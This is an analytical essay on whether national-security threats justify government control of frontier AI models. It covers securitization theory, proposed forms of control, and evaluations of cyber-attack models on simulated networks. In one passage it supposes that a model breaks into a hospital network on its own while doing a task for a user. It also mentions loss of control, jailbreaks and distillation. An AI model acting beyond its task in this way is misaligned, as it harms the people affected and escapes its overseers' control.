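# Whether National-Security Threats Justify Government Control of Frontier AI Models

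## What do "national-security framing" and "government control" mean?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are useful to armies, spies and criminals as well as to ordinary businesses. Many officials, and some of the companies that build these systems, fear that hostile states or groups could use them to do great harm. People often conclude that governments should control who may build, hold and use them. Whether this follows depends a good deal on which threat and which kind of control they mean.

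In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human security researchers (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic did not release it to the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations received access, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. It also relays the company's claims that the model found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and produced 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Project Glasswing* that the purpose was to give defenders "a head start". Six months later, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company announced three tiers of access for which security professionals may apply.

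In this account, Anthropic set the terms of access both times. A model that finds security flaws is as useful to a gang trying to hold a hospital's network to ransom as it is to a hospital trying to repair it. Someone has to tell these applicants for access apart, and it is not obvious that a private company should do this, or that a government would do it better.

### The technical terms

Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Models drop out of this class as newer ones overtake them. A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

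Most of what a government can do depends on where the weights are. Under hosted access, customers use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and nobody can recall the copies. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, an advocacy paper from the America First Policy Institute, says that neither developers nor the US government can limit the spread and use of open-weight systems. A summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, makes the weaker claim that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. On either account, control over open weights has to come before publication, which is why the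 Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety.

Distillation and jailbreaks are two ways around hosted access that do not require stealing a model's weights. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it copies the other's abilities. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. Guards at a data centre cannot stop either, because both work through the ordinary service that paying customers use.

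### Four ways of describing the danger

The national-security framing presents AI risk mainly as what adversaries could do with powerful models or gain from them. An adversary is any state or group that the government concerned treats as hostile. This framing became prominent rather late. According to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, policymakers had long treated semiconductors and telecommunications networks as national-security matters, while most people saw AI as a social revolution that raised ethical and economic questions.

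There are at least three other ways to describe the danger. The first focuses on accidents and loss of control, where the model does something its developers and users did not intend. The second focuses on harm to consumers and to people's rights, and the third on the concentration of power in whoever holds the best models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses partly similar categories, dividing risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, but it has no separate section on concentration of power.

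Suppose somebody uses a model like Mythos Preview to break into a hospital's computers. An official who thinks in terms of national security will want to know whether a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang got hold of the model. The remedy is to keep it from them by vetting users, guarding the weights and perhaps barring foreign customers. Vetting doesn't help if the model breaks in by itself while carrying out a task for a legitimate user. In that case, it helps to test how the model behaves, confine it while it works, and hold back its release until the developer has corrected the fault.

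A consumer advocate can focus on the patients who lost their records and waited for treatment, whoever the attacker was. The advocate would seek duties to repair known flaws, notice to those affected, and compensation from the hospital or its software supplier. Someone worried about concentrated power will care more about how few organisations could have carried out the break-in. If one government, or one company and its chosen partners, can enter almost any network, the remedy is to widen defensive access, publish the criteria for it, and have courts and legislatures oversee whoever holds the model.

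These remedies can work against each other. Giving the model only to fifty vetted organisations reduces the chance that a hostile group obtains it, but also gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else. If a government takes over the model to keep it from foreign spies, that does not by itself reduce the risk that the model misbehaves in the government's hands.

People use the national-security label to cover more than adversaries. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, counts reliable and controllable AI behaviour among US national-security interests, alongside limits on misuse and a lasting geopolitical advantage. These are all reasonable concerns for a state, but an argument for government control based on foreign hackers needs different evidence from one based on unreliable models. A label that covers both makes it easy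 to offer evidence for one and draw conclusions about the other. The narrower sense, which covers only what adversaries could do or gain, avoids this problem.

Even in the narrow sense, the framing does not by itself favour more control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that national security requires light regulation of AI companies, describes how the companies adopted the language of security when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that economic and national-security interests are best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". On this view, the adversary is a reason to regulate less, because rules would slow the home country down. Anyone who cites the adversary to justify government control therefore needs the further premise that the benefit of control, in weakening the adversary or protecting against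 it, would outweigh the harm of slower development.

Some evidence links the choice of words to the choice of remedy. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded the language of twenty-five texts by US agencies, scientific organisations and news outlets. They distinguish talk of threats, which involves an identifiable enemy and urgent countermeasures, from talk of risks, which involves diffuse causes and continuing management. They counted 696 references to China in the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Of all codings in that report, 10.67% were for "militarization" and 3.34% for "regulation". In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%.

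The contrast is large, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because Congress had set up the commission to consider defence and an executive order is itself an instrument of regulation. One would expect much of the difference whatever either body believed about AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also emphasise institutional mandates as an explanation. The counts do show that two parts of the same government described the same technology in quite different terms within a few years.

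### The ladder of government control

"Government control" covers any state power over a model's development, release, users or ownership. Its forms differ so much that supporting one does not imply supporting another. The table lists seven of them, ordered roughly by how much decision-making power they shift from the company to the state.

| Form of control | What the state may do | What the company still decides |
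|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Examine a model that the developer offers | Whether to offer it, and whether to release it |
| A say over early users | Help to choose, or reject, the organisations that receive a restricted model first | Whether and when to release the model more widely |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Require tests and forbid the release of a model that fails | The release of any model that passes |
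| Licensing | Require permission to build or release a model, and withdraw that permission | Its conduct within the terms of the licence |
| Export control | Forbid access by, or transfer to, foreign countries, firms or persons | Its dealings with customers whom the order does not cover |
| Part ownership | Hold shares, with whatever votes the deal carries | Daily management |
| State-run project | Build and hold the models | Little, except as a contractor |

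Several of these already exist or have serious supporters. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release. It describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which sets up a voluntary government review of new models, as stopping short of formal licensing. It also mentions a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. Legislators can evidently propose mandatory testing out of concern for rights, without mentioning an adversary.

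*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives examples of stronger government control. The European Union's AI Office can require access to general-purpose models and evaluate them under published law. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. President Trump and other officials have spoken favourably of government stakes in AI companies, after the government's deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a commission on relations with China, which in 2024 recommended to Congress a state-run programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

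The table's order is only approximate. An export-control letter can cut off access to a model overnight, whereas a minority shareholding might give the state no say over any particular release. A government can also exert control without touching the model at all. The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* cites US export controls on advanced chips, which limit who can train a frontier model but involve no public ownership of the firms that do. A voluntary arrangement may also become compulsory, since, as RUSI remarks of the June directive, a government can command what companies offer freely.

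### Securitization

The best-known account of how governments come to use the more drastic of these powers, and why people accept it, is securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that warrants exceptional measures. The theory draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some speech is also action, as when somebody names a ship, and it treats calling something a threat to survival as a political act.

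Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes four parts of securitization. A speaker, usually a person or body with authority, such as a minister, presents something as under threat and as having a claim to survive. This is the "referent object", which is often the state but may be an economy, a culture or a natural environment. An audience, which may be the public or a smaller group of political or military leaders, has to accept the claim; until it does, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". The fourth part is the exceptional measure, which goes beyond the ordinary rules of politics.

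A minister might declare that the flaw-finding model would endanger the nation's power supply if an enemy obtained it. Parliament might agree that the danger is too urgent for the usual procedure. The minister would then take over the list of permitted users by secret order, with no hearing or appeal for those left off it. If Parliament instead debated a testing law, heard from the companies and passed the law with amendments, the issue would stay within normal politics, however seriously everyone took the danger.

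This distinction divides the ladder of control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that requiring developers to report their training and test results fits easily within normal politics, since medicines and aviation have comparable rules. They think a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. They also show that the referent object, the thing under threat, need not be a nation. Scientists who warn of human extinction from AI name humanity as the referent object, which favours agreements between rival states, whereas a threat to one nation favours seeking an advantage over its rivals. The loss-of-control framing can therefore be securitized as readily as the national-security one.

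The theory describes how people construct threats. It cannot determine whether a threat is real, and its founders did not intend it to. Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, quotes their statement that they do not try "to decide whether it is really a threat". Critics of government control sometimes overlook this limit. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of terrorism, which kills far fewer people each year than traffic accidents do but has justified surveillance and war. The comparison illustrates how societies choose what to treat as an emergency, but it does not show that terrorism is harmless. Similarly, evidence that officials have securitized frontier AI does not prove them wrong about the threat. RUSI, which applies the theory to access to these models, concedes that frontier AI warrants security attention in some respects. It objects that a small group decides who may use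 the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

By Floyd's account, however, the founders regard securitization as wrong in all but a few circumstances, because they expect it to shut down democratic debate and provoke other states into countermeasures. Floyd argues that it can be permissible depending on whom it benefits, which calls for a moral test that the original theory lacks. She also drops the requirement that an audience accept the claim. For her, securitization has happened once someone changes what they do and cites the threat as the justification. This definition suits AI policy fairly well, because an order sent to a company by letter may have no identifiable audience beforehand.

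Floyd's version also allows a comparison between the warning and the action that follows it. She studied the Clinton administrations, which declared environmental decline a danger to the American people, and found that their practice did not match the declaration. She concluded that the administrations, not the American people, had benefited from the language of security. Similarly, if a minister warns that foreign hackers will turn a new model on hospitals, anyone can check whether the hospitals then received help with their defences or the minister's office merely acquired new powers over the model.

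## What is the argument for putting powerful models in trusted hands first?

People who want governments to control frontier models seldom set out the whole argument. Its best-known versions share roughly these steps:

1. Some AI models give whoever uses them a large advantage in attack, for instance by finding software flaws or helping to design a pathogen.
2. Hostile states and groups want these models. Unless somebody stops them, they will get them by stealing the weights, using the ordinary service, copying the model through distillation, or building their own.
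3. If defenders have the models first, they can use the head start to prepare.
4. Companies cannot secure the models, or choose who may use them, well enough on their own.
5. A government can.
6. Therefore, the government should control who may build, hold and use these models.

The first five steps are claims of fact. Someone could accept all of them and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on three inferences: that the threat justifies excluding people, that a state should do the excluding, and that it should be this particular state.

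### From threat to exclusion

Defenders want a model that finds software flaws, even if criminals want it too, so restricting it isn't necessarily the best response. Much depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, should spread widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They believe that AI favours attack in at least two areas. In biology, a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. In power and water systems, operators may leave flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, because the system cannot stop running or because the firm that wrote the software has closed. They concede that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier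 to defend. By their reasoning, the case for restricting access is stronger for a model that designs viruses than for one that finds flaws in browsers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an opposing camp, which would publish the weights of advanced American models and sell chips to whoever can pay. Its members argue that AI favours defence, so the models pose no real security threat even if China or terrorists use them. Both camps agree that hostile groups will get hold of whatever is freely available, but they disagree about whether this creates a real security threat, and premise 2 does not help settle that question.

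Exclusion would also have to work against each of the routes in premise 2. Vetting customers would not stop a thief from copying the weights, and neither vetting nor guards would stop a state from training its own model. Only a shortage of inputs such as chips, or an agreement with that state, could prevent that. Someone who takes the threat very seriously may therefore prefer an agreement. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known advocates of a government project, does not adequately consider a pause in development and is too pessimistic about international collaboration.

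### From exclusion to state control

That advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a long manifesto, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In its chapter on government, "IV. The Project", he argues that a private company probably could not protect its model weights if China's intelligence service made stealing them its top priority. He says protection would take help from American intelligence agencies, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and physical defence of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has spies or other access inside them. If this is true, it supports the premise that companies cannot secure their models, but it weakens the premise about a head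 start, since an adversary already inside the laboratories would not be far behind.

However, a company that cannot keep out foreign spies may need help rather than state control. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that security agencies tell companies what they know about hackers' methods, that the law allow more thorough background checks on job applicants, and that governments require penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Under these proposals, the state contributes information and legal powers that only it has, while the company keeps the model and makes most of the decisions about it. Premise 4 supports this arrangement just as well as it supports state control.

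Aschenbrenner has a further argument that does favour state command, but it concerns concentrated power rather than what adversaries could do or gain. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to be so powerful that the head of a company could use it to overthrow the US government. He asks the reader to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. On this view, no chief executive should control superintelligence, however well he guards it and however peaceful the rest of the world is. This may be a good reason for public control, but citing foreign espionage does not establish it.

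### From state control to control by this state

Premise 5 is about "a government" and the conclusion is about "the government". A French official could accept every premise and conclude that France should control the models on which its ministries and hospitals rely. A Chinese official could do the same, counting the United States among the hostile states. Deciding which government should have control requires claims about particular states, such as how competent they are, what restrains them, and whose security they would protect.

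Aschenbrenner argues that the American government is a better choice than American companies because its courts, its constitution, and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders have restrained its power for hundreds of years, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He thinks government involvement is necessary whichever administration is in office. But he is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he calls its competence perhaps the most important open question. This is a large concession, because premise 5 is almost entirely a claim that such a project would be competent.

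Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the export-control order Anthropic received two days later also cut off close allies, many of which were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. An allied government can accept the warnings about hostile hackers and still doubt that control from Washington makes its own hospitals safer.

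### Denial, time and a lasting lead

Advocates also conflate three aims: denying a dangerous model to adversaries, giving defenders time, and securing a lasting lead over rival states. These aims require different kinds of control.

| Aim | What counts as success | How long control must last | How strict it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying a model to adversaries | No hostile group obtains a model that can do serious harm | As long as the model could do that harm | Very strict, since one leak of the weights defeats it |
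| Giving defenders time | Defenders make the important repairs before attackers have an equally good model | Until they finish the repairs, which could take weeks or years | Moderate, since many defenders need access and a late leak does less damage |
| Securing a lasting lead | The home side's best model stays ahead of the rival's | Indefinitely, starting again with each new model | Strict for new models, research ideas and chips, but looser for old models |

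If the aim of restricting a model is to give defenders time, somebody must find the flaws in existing software, write the repairs and install them before the model is widely released. Hendrycks and colleagues defend restrictions partly on the grounds that keeping AI from terrorists, though not a permanent solution, gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. A water company, for example, might run its pumps on software that nobody has updated for ten years. If it does nothing while the model is restricted, the delay only postpones the attack.

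The aim also affects who should receive the model. Giving defenders time means sharing it with the many people who maintain the world's software. Each additional recipient could leak it, so anyone trying to keep the model from adversaries would want to share it with fewer people. A state that seeks a lead over its rivals may also not want every flaw repaired, because its own spies could exploit the ones that stay secret.

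Denial and a lead have different implications for old models. Aschenbrenner is content for developers to publish models that are a couple of years behind the best, so that the benefits spread. This is consistent with keeping a lead, which depends only on how far ahead the best model is, but much harder to reconcile with denial. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help him make a weapon, and a model that could do this two years ago still can. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree never to release the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, which is a limit on absolute capability.

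Nobody has said convincingly how long a lead needs to be. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could decide a war. Amodei compares a nation that lacks powerful AI, or is even three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If a lead matters this much, a government will always have a reason to extend the controls that protect it. Aschenbrenner expects companies to pursue civilian uses freely once the world has stabilised, but a cautious official could always say that it hasn't stabilised yet.

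### What the main versions ask of the state

Aschenbrenner's main claim is a prediction that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at all mental work. He does not think this requires outright nationalisation. The government might form a joint venture with the laboratories and the big cloud-computing companies, or deal with them as the Pentagon deals with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In a footnote he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

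He thinks regulation would be too slow. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run for safety while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights. He compares this to fighting a war, which needs a chain of command. The argument depends heavily on AI progress being as sudden as he expects, and he allows that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly.

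Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar project its first recommendation, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. The two specific actions listed under the recommendation are milder than the name, which suggests a secret government laboratory. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that the project receives national priority. These measures could speed up American companies without giving the state much say over who uses their models. They are plainly meant to secure a lead in AI, and neither would by itself keep anything from terrorists.

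Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project, mainly because they expect rivals to sabotage it. They picture a desert compound that satellites could easily observe, which goes beyond what the commission's two actions describe. Their own proposals on the spread of AI target what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They consider it implausible to protect AI secrets from the most capable states. They say that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. They hope China will help, since it doesn't want terrorists to obtain these models any more than the United States does.

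Hendrycks and colleagues would have the state license sales of advanced chips and track where the chips go. The state would also require tests of a model's safeguards against misuse, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. But companies, rather than the state, would decide who uses each model. They would check their customers' identities and could, for example, let a virologist ask questions that an anonymous account may not. Hendrycks and colleagues reject licences for developers because they think good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause great harm. So they accept that the threat is grave but reject much of premises 4 and 5.

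Amodei would give the state a stronger power over release. A qualified third party would have to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

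This power would not really put models in trusted hands, because a model that failed would be off the market for trustworthy customers too. Amodei does sort by trust in foreign policy, where he wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Less friendly countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He has long emphasised the benefits that such a coalition could share, and his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the risks as the only thing between people and a fundamentally positive future. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the strategy the "entente", and argues that it is against the United States' own security interests.

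*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) makes a more defensive version of the argument. Eric Schmidt co-wrote both this paper and *Superintelligence Strategy*. Zelikow and his colleagues also want to secure an advantage for democracies, but the Hoover Institution's summary of their paper starts from the need to find out what dangerous enemies can do with frontier AI and to counter it. According to the summary, the government can do this only by using frontier AI itself, in partnership with private companies. This is a good reason to give the state early access to the best models, but not to refuse them to anyone else.

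These authors all believe that powerful AI is a matter of national security, but they disagree about whether the state should command its development, buy it, test it, or mostly guard the chips. Much of the disagreement comes from whom they fear. For those who fear losing a race to superintelligence with China, stolen research ideas would be a disaster, and a secure national project looks attractive. Those who fear a terrorist cult worry more about the publication of a dangerous model than about Chinese espionage, and they see China as a potential partner.

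### How far does the comparison with nuclear material go?

Most of these works compare AI with nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner writes that AGI will turn out to be "more like nukes than the internet". He proposes a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which other countries would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not building it themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

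The comparison between AI and nuclear technology holds up well in some respects. Nuclear physics produced both power stations and bombs, and a model that can help a virologist find a treatment may help somebody else make a weapon. Both technologies become more dangerous as more people hold them, and both are very hard to take back. Enemies can also cooperate to limit their spread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which served both countries' interests.

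The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for models. Inspectors can detect stolen uranium by measuring a shipment before and after its journey. They can also count chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But when a thief copies a model's weights, nothing is missing when the owner checks, and the thief can make a thousand more copies for almost nothing. Tracking every chip makes it harder to train a frontier model or run one on a large scale, but it will not reveal a stolen copy on the computers of someone who already has enough chips.

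Hosted access has no close nuclear equivalent. Customers can use a hosted model's answers to train another model, through distillation, whereas a reactor's customers cannot turn electricity back into uranium. Some of the answers may also be dangerous in themselves. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that American export controls fit weights fairly neatly, but that it is far from clear whether a foreigner who uses a model remotely has received an "export". He adds that controls on the weights alone would not reach ordinary users but would bar some of the developer's own foreign researchers, possibly including people needed to fix the model.

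Frontier models also differ from nuclear weapons in who owns them. The US government ran the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner notes that private companies may make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. If frontier models belonged in the same class, no company should hold one. Aschenbrenner does not ask for this, and he admits that his own project would give private companies a larger role than any earlier program for weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply the nuclear comparison selectively, since they would not require AI developers to hold a licence, although nuclear operators need one.

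Civilian use is probably the greatest difference. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the pattern of the jet aircraft, where Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But frontier models have reached civilians first. Just Security reports that by June 2026, Anthropic could object that the government was recalling a commercial model available to hundreds of millions of people. No government ever had to take enriched uranium away from that many customers. A government also can't easily leave customers only a model's harmless abilities, because repairing a program takes much the same skill as breaking into one.

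Amodei uses the nuclear comparison more cautiously. He thinks frontier models currently resemble cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed or misused. He allows that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon, and may then need stricter measures. His example is biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the harm could be far worse than from a cyberattack. Officials who compare models to uranium should therefore say which capability they mean. The comparison may justify tightly restricting access to a model that can design a pandemic, but it is a much weaker argument for restricting one that finds software flaws.

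## How real is the threat, and how long can control hold it off?

Two claims in the argument for government control can be checked directly against evidence. The first is that some models give attackers a large advantage, and the second is that hostile states and groups are trying to get hold of those models. The evidence for the first claim is strong for attacks on computer networks and much weaker for biological attacks. The evidence for the second is one recent conviction and many accusations by companies and officials, which outsiders cannot easily check.

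### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has run some of the most careful public tests. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to complete control. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

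By May, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that capability can jump like this without a new model release. This is a problem for a government that wants to control models by name, because customers may be using a different version a month after it examines one.

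These simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, are easier targets than many real ones. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start and built an attack route into it. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The finding is still serious for a clinic or town council with no security staff.

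AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

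The conditions still favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, along with a Windows security feature that did not work well inside the simulation. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A mistake in setting up the network gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The fictional company also kept all its systems on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

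Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. In April, it was fair to say that models had beaten only an undefended network with a planted route through it. The main remaining doubt now is whether they can succeed against skilled defenders.

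AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The exact rate is uncertain, since AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and it has timed few experts on those. The direction is clear enough, and it makes any fixed threshold for a "dangerous" model hard to maintain. Within a few months of Mythos Preview's first success on The Last Ones, four publicly released closed models had solved it.

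### How much do models help a novice in biology?

Making a virus takes physical work in a laboratory, so a model that answers written questions about virology better than most experts may still be of little use to a beginner who can't keep cell cultures alive.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use the same resources plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

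The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been without them, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that a person with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

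The chat logs help explain why the benefit was not larger. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 68.8% of them succeeded at that task, compared with 55.3% of the others. But the models often made mistakes when a task required choosing particular genetic sequences and materials. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than anything else, including any single language model.

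This trial gives little support to the claim that a model from mid-2025 could turn a novice into a capable virologist. It does not cover trained biologists, who might know which answers to distrust, or the models of late 2026. For now, the argument for restricting biological help depends mostly on how terrible a single successful attack would be. Advocates of restriction should acknowledge this rather than imply that experiments have already shown a large effect.

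### Theft, espionage and distillation

In January 2026, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about AI to benefit China, the newspaper Mint reports. The case supports the claim that people inside AI companies steal for a rival state, but it does not show that anyone has stolen a frontier model, because he took documents rather than weights.

In October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, hid an audio recorder behind a television in one of the company's executive conference rooms. The allegations are untested and, as Mint describes them, don't include working for a foreign government. Mint also relays a New York Times report that American intelligence agencies regard an executive at a Singapore cloud company as a Chinese intelligence asset. The chipmaker Nvidia, whose customers include that company, said its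 contacts with her were not unusual. Outsiders cannot examine the agencies' evidence, so such reports deserve less weight than a conviction.

Anthropic's November 2025 account of an espionage campaign is more directly about the misuse of models. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful and its monitoring as good. If the account is accurate, the attackers did not need to steal any weights, because they could use the ordinary service. But because Anthropic hosted the model, it could see what they were doing and close their accounts.

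Accusations of distillation are more common and harder to assess. A developer can notice thousands of suspicious accounts asking similar questions, but usually cannot see what customers do with the answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out only five weeks after Fable, so if Moonshot did distill Fable, it worked quickly.

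Even if the accusations are true, the copies may not be as good as the originals. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, and cites the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.1.

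Government tests of Kimi K3 offer some evidence for each side. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in 41 tries, while the best American models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average. If Moonshot did distil an American model, it apparently failed to copy the ability that attackers would value most.

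### Break-ins by developers' own agents

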